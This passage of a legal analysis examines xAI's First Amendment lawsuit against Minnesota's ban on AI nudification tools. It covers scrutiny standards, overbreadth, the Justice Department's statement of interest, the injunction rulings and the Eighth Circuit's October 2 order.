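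Users also have little reason to sue themselves, since the act does not penalize them. A satirist, for example, would have to complain that a company had withdrawn a feature for fear of the law. In a similar situation, the Supreme Court let booksellers argue on behalf of their customers in *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988). If a court ruled that xAI could not do the same for its users, another plaintiff would probably bring the same challenge.

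### Whether the law depends on content

A law is content-based if it restricts speech because of the speech's subject or message. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, and few survive it. If a law restricts speech for another reason, such as to limit noise, courts apply a milder test called intermediate scrutiny.

| What the court asks | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
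| How important is the state's aim? | It must be substantial | It must be compelling |
| How closely does the law fit the aim? | It must not burden substantially more speech than necessary | It must be the least restrictive way to achieve the aim |
| What if a narrower law is possible? | That alone does not defeat the law | The law fails if the narrower one would be at least as effective |

xAI's argument for strict scrutiny is simple. To find out whether a tool has nudified someone, a court has to look at the picture and see whether it shows an intimate part. If the same software had put the same person in a raincoat, the law would not apply.

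The state replies that the law regulates what a tool can do rather than what people say with it. In *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, the case about digital locks on DVDs, the court compared selling software that breaks the locks to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores. The state also cites *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which another federal appeals court upheld an order against a website that posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The order targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, which the court held was not speech.

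An important difference between these cases and Minnesota's is that Minnesota's law depends on what the edited picture shows. A program that unlocks DVDs works the same way on any film, and the law against it applies regardless of what is on the disc. Grok Imagine edits pictures, and Minnesota forbids only edits that produce a particular result.

Another of the state's arguments comes from cases about strip clubs. In *City of Erie v. Pap's A.M.* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld a city's ban on public nudity, which prevented dancers from performing fully nude. The lead opinion reasoned that the city was trying to reduce crime and other "secondary effects" around the clubs, not to suppress the dancers' message. But a fake nude harms a woman because of what it shows, not through side effects in the neighborhood.

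The state is right that the law does not favor one opinion over another, since it treats nudified images of a senator and a pop star alike. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), however, the Supreme Court held that a law that singles out a subject is content-based even if it is neutral between opinions and the government's motives are good. The Court softened this rule in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), which the state cites. There, the Court allowed a city to treat signs advertising something on the same site differently from other signs, although an official had to read a sign to classify it. Minnesota's law differs because a judge applying it has to know what the picture depicts, while the official in Austin needed to know only where the advertised thing was.

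The claim that the law is content-based is therefore probably xAI's strongest, but a recent decision may help the state answer it. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law that made pornographic websites check visitors' ages, even though the law singled out sexual material. The majority reasoned that Texas had the power to keep such material from children and that the burden on adults was incidental. Minnesota could argue that it is using its power to stop abusive images and that the burden on satirists is also incidental. The comparison is imperfect because adults in Texas could still see the material after proving their age, while Minnesota's law has no similar option for someone who wants a realistic AI image for a lawful purpose.

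### How much lawful speech the law covers

xAI has brought a facial challenge, which means that it asks the court to reject the law as written and not just as applied to particular pictures. The test comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The lower courts had concentrated on the main feeds of the largest platforms. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because nobody had worked out what else the laws covered, such as direct messages or online marketplaces.

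Under *Moody*, a court first identifies everything the law applies to. It then decides which of those applications violate the First Amendment, and strikes down the whole law only if they are substantial in relation to the legitimate ones. The challenger has to supply the evidence, and the Supreme Court warned that such cases are "hard to win".

This is the weakest part of xAI's case so far. The company gives memorable examples of lawful images that the act might forbid, but no figures on how common such images are. According to the state, xAI's evidence for the injunction consisted of one employee's declaration and a copy of a company policy. The coloring pages and restored family photographs in its complaint do not help, because the law does not restrict them. xAI could probably strengthen its evidence by sampling Grok's image edits and counting how many would be both lawful and covered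 by the act.

The state's numbers do not settle the question. According to The Next Web, the state cited a figure at the August 19 hearing that about 95 percent of deepfake images are nonconsensual and sexually explicit. That is close to the 96 percent that RAINN gave legislators, and probably no more reliable. It also does not measure the law's applications, because a count of sexual deepfakes could leave out most edits that put someone in running shorts. But *Moody* puts the burden on xAI, so the lack of good numbers favors the state.

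The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says the First Amendment does not protect pornographic images of children, obscene material or revenge porn at all. The law can apply to many such images, but the office simplifies the precedents.

For revenge porn, it cites the Minnesota Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *State v. Casillas*. The court upheld the statute because it was narrow enough to pass strict scrutiny, without holding that such images lack protection. Among other things, the statute required the prosecutor to prove a lack of consent and included exemptions for matters such as public interest and scientific research. House File 1606 has neither feature, so *Casillas* supports the state's aim more than the act's wording.

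For images of children, the state relies on *New York v. Ferber* (1982), which concerned sexual performances by real children. The Eighth Circuit considered a fake in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), in which a man had put a girl's face on the body of an adult woman having sex. The court applied strict scrutiny rather than treating the picture as automatically unprotected, because nobody had abused a child to make it. It still upheld the conviction because the picture could seriously harm the girl. The precedent supports Minnesota on the most serious images, though it is more complicated than the state suggests.

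The comparison may then depend on whether the state may forbid realistic AI pictures that show adults in swimwear without their consent. If a man has an AI tool put a colleague in a bikini, the picture is not obscene and she is not a child, so none of the state's three categories clearly covers it. If the state may forbid such pictures, they add greatly to the law's legitimate applications, because people made a great many of them with Grok in January. Otherwise, they count against the law. Neither side's filings contain a good estimate of how many there are.

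If Minnesota's courts read "intimate part" narrowly, the ban would not cover most of xAI's best-known examples, but it would still cover those in which people consent to a nude image of themselves.

xAI could also win something smaller than the defeat of the whole law. A court might hold that Minnesota cannot apply the act to a particular kind of satire, for instance, and leave the rest in force. The state says that it is too early for such a claim because it has never used the law against the company.

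### Whether a narrower law would work

If strict scrutiny applies, the state must show that no less restrictive law would be as effective. In its motion, xAI pointed to existing laws that deal with sharing, including Minnesota's 2023 act on sexual deepfakes and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. Besides a safe harbor, its lawyer suggested at the hearing that Minnesota could make the new law depend on consent and distribution.

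In its brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office answers that rules on sharing act too late, and compares relying on them to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. The argument is convincing on sharing. Kelley, Guistolise and Hurley found that the older laws did not help them, and the surge of Grok images in January came after Congress had made it a crime to publish such pictures.

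But a narrower law can also apply before anyone shares a picture. The California, Texas and European laws all do, and they allow more lawful images than Minnesota's because they make allowances for consent or safeguards. The state argues in its brief that none of xAI's alternatives targets the technology, which is a fair description of the laws in xAI's motion but does not address laws like these.

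The state could argue that these laws would be less effective, because a user can lie about consent and a company can exaggerate its safeguards. That might justify a strict consent rule, such as requiring written proof from the person in the picture, but it less clearly justifies banning the image even when the company has reliable proof. The lack of a consent exception is therefore probably the law's greatest weakness under strict scrutiny. It would matter less under intermediate scrutiny, because Minnesota would not have to choose the narrowest law available.

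The state also compares its law to the "targeted blocking" that the Supreme Court preferred to a ban in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000). In that case, the phrase meant that a cable company would block a sexual channel for households that asked. Minnesota's law targets one feature of a product, but it blocks that feature for everyone, including people who want it for a lawful reason.

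The two sides also differ on what xAI has conceded. The state says the company accepts that Minnesota has a compelling interest in blocking AI-generated sexual imagery. But in the passage the state quotes from xAI's motion, the company accepts only a "legitimate interest" in prohibiting people from disseminating fake nudes of real people without their consent. xAI can therefore still argue that the state has less reason to regulate a picture that nobody shares, or one that the subject wanted.

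All Rise News reports that two free-speech groups, the ACLU of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, also thought some of the law's language went too far, though the ACLU of Minnesota had endorsed an earlier version of the bill. Kosseff thought xAI had strong arguments, particularly on consent, but also that Minnesota was in a better position than California had been when a court blocked much of its law on election deepfakes. Fake pictures of candidates are closer to political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly.

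### The Justice Department's statement

On August 18, the day before the hearing, the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a document in which the federal government gives its views without joining a lawsuit. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, signed it.

Many accounts present the statement as support for xAI. Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* does so in its headline but notes that the department did not explicitly ask the judge to grant the injunction. Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026) describes the filing more neutrally, as a comparison of the state law with federal laws against the same kind of harm. The comparison did favor xAI's position, however.

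The department said it shared Minnesota's goal but objected to how the state had written its law. According to The Next Web, the department pointed out that federal law requires a person to act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern, and applies to images of adults only if they did not consent. It gave the example of an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which federal law would not cover but Minnesota's might.

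This supports xAI's claim that a narrower law is possible, but it is weaker evidence that federal law is enough. The department said federal law already addresses the same conduct. However, the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover a fake nude of an adult that the user never shares, the gap Minnesota set out to fill.

The rest of the statement was about policy. The department cited executive orders calling for one national standard on AI instead of "50 discordant state ones", and warned states against "excessive measures" that could hold back the industry. An executive order cannot by itself override a state law, and a law's effect on the AI industry does not determine whether it violates the First Amendment.

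### The ruling on the restraining order

xAI filed its request for emergency relief on July 29, three days before the law was due to take effect. It wanted either a preliminary injunction before August 1 or a temporary restraining order, which would stop enforcement for a short time until the judge could hear the arguments. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a timeline of the case, notes that the company would not have needed the restraining order if Minnesota had promised not to enforce the law.

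Judge Donovan Frank asked the two sides to try to agree on a way to keep things as they were, but they could not. On July 31 he refused the restraining order, and the law took effect the next day. Frank (2026) explained in *Order* that the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that it did not face immediate harm. He scheduled a hearing on the preliminary injunction for August 19.

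### The ruling on the preliminary injunction

Federal courts in Minnesota consider four things when someone asks for a preliminary injunction: how likely the person is to win the case, whether they will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how that harm compares with the harm an injunction would do to others, and the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money cannot make up for it later.

Plaintiffs in free-speech cases often argue that any loss of First Amendment rights is irreparable, so showing a likely violation is enough to prove irreparable harm. According to the state's brief, the Eighth Circuit rejected that argument in *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026). It reversed an injunction because the plaintiffs had not separately proved irreparable harm, without considering whether they were likely to win.

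On September 4, Frank denied xAI's request in a 14-page ruling. He relied mainly on the company's delay. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes him as writing that the company would have acted more quickly "if xAI genuinely feared irreparable harm." He also found that xAI had not shown it was likely to face penalties or lose business soon.

The Eighth Circuit had recently ruled the same way on Minnesota's election deepfake law. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, state legislator Mary Franson asked for an injunction against the law's ban on certain deepfakes before elections. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court denied her request because she had waited 16 months after the law passed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) notes that her challenge could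 continue.

xAI's delay was much shorter. It sued 81 days after the governor signed House File 1606, before the law had taken effect. The state's better comparison is with three lawsuits against another 2026 Minnesota law, a ban on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Those plaintiffs had all sued by June 3, which gave the court time to hear them before their law took effect, also on August 1. xAI could have done the same. Its late filing is a good reason to doubt that it saw an emergency, but it reveals nothing about whether the law restricts other people's speech.

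Frank sided with the state on the balance of harms. He wrote that Minnesota had acted on its conclusion that stopping users after harmful images circulate "is not enough". He cited as evidence the estimate of 3 million sexualized images that RAINN had given to legislators. In the passage that All Rise News quotes, he attributes those images to "AI-nudification technology". But the count included swimwear and was not limited to edited photographs of real people. There was other evidence of serious harm, so correcting the number would probably not have changed the outcome.

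The ruling did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. According to AI Challenge Watch, Frank did not discuss how likely xAI was to win. He expected to reach the constitutional questions soon because the state had asked him to dismiss the lawsuit. All Rise News called the ruling a defeat for the Justice Department as well as xAI, but the department had not asked for an injunction.

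### Grok's changes in Minnesota

xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared the penalties, as MPR News (2026) reported. By the time Frank ruled, it had done so. eWeek reports that the company had disabled nudification for users in the state and given Grok Imagine restrictions that applied only there. xAI also told the court that it was now moderating over 10 percent more image-editing requests from Minnesota.

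These changes counted against xAI's request. An operator whose tool no longer nudifies pictures has little reason to expect the ruinous penalties xAI had warned of. The remaining harms were mainly the cost of the changes and the possible loss of customers, and Frank was not persuaded that xAI would soon suffer either. The state added that financial losses are not irreparable and that xAI could evidently adjust its product without much trouble.

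A reasonable objection to this reasoning is that when a law makes people give up lawful speech out of caution, that self-censorship is itself a First Amendment injury, and a company should not lose its case because it complied. If some of the additional requests that Grok now moderates are for satire or ordinary swimwear, Minnesota users have already lost some lawful speech.

The 10 percent figure does not show how often that happens. The extra moderation might consist almost entirely of blocking attempts to undress people, as the legislature intended. xAI's case would be considerably stronger if it showed which lawful requests it began to refuse on August 1.

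### The October 2 order

xAI appealed on the day of the ruling. It also asked Frank to stop enforcement while the appeal went on, and he refused. Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reports that he stood by his findings on delay and irreparable harm. The company then took the same request to the Eighth Circuit, where it disputed the finding that it had waited too long.

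The Eighth Circuit granted the request on Friday, October 2, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. The order stops enforcement while the appeal is pending, but the judges have not yet decided whether Frank was wrong. CBS News therefore goes too far in saying that the court "overturned" the September decision.

The order is still a good sign for xAI. Courts ordinarily consider the same kinds of questions before granting an injunction during an appeal as they do for a preliminary injunction, including who is likely to win, so the judges probably thought xAI had at least a serious case. But because the judges gave no reasons, nobody outside the court can tell whether they were impressed by the argument about content, the lack of a consent exception or something else. The attorney general's office said it "respectfully but strongly" disagreed and would keep defending the law.

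### Who the order protects

MPR News and CBS News both describe the whole law as on hold, but neither quotes the sentence from the order. There are good reasons to think the order's legal effect is narrower.

xAI's original motion asked Frank to bar enforcement "against xAI", as he recorded in his July order. The company did not sue on behalf of other operators. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions that go further than necessary to give the plaintiff complete relief. To protect xAI, the Eighth Circuit needed only to stop the attorney general from using the law against xAI.

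The order therefore probably protects only xAI, unless its wording is unusually broad. The attorney general could still enforce the law against the owner of a website whose only function is to digitally undress people. He might choose not to while the appeal is pending, because any defendant would raise the same constitutional arguments, but the order does not require him to wait.

Victims can most likely still sue, even if the operator is xAI, because the attorney general is the only defendant and an injunction does not normally bind people who are not parties to the case. The Supreme Court addressed a related problem in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), a challenge to a Texas abortion law that private citizens enforced by suing. It held that abortion clinics could not get an order against state judges or court clerks to stop such lawsuits in advance.

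In a private lawsuit, a Minnesota judge would probably take the Eighth Circuit's view of the First Amendment seriously but would not have to follow it, because only the US Supreme Court's First Amendment decisions bind state courts.

If the courts eventually uphold the law, the attorney general might still seek penalties from xAI for violations committed while the injunction was in force. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), Justice John Paul Stevens argued that an injunction does not give permanent immunity, and Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that it ordinarily should. The Supreme Court did not settle the question. A cautious company might therefore keep its Minnesota restrictions in place.

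### Where the case stands

The Eighth Circuit must still decide whether Frank was right to deny the preliminary injunction. It could rule only on delay and irreparable harm, or it could also consider how likely xAI is to win.

Frank has not yet ruled on the state's motion to dismiss, filed on August 19. MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026) reports that the motion relies on the same main arguments as the August brief, including that xAI has no relevant First Amendment interest of its own. Frank postponed the hearing on the motion at both sides' request while he considered the injunction. If he grants the motion, the lawsuit could end without a trial, though xAI could appeal. If he denies it, xAI could gather the evidence that *Moody* requires.

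Neither court had publicly issued a further ruling by early December 2026.
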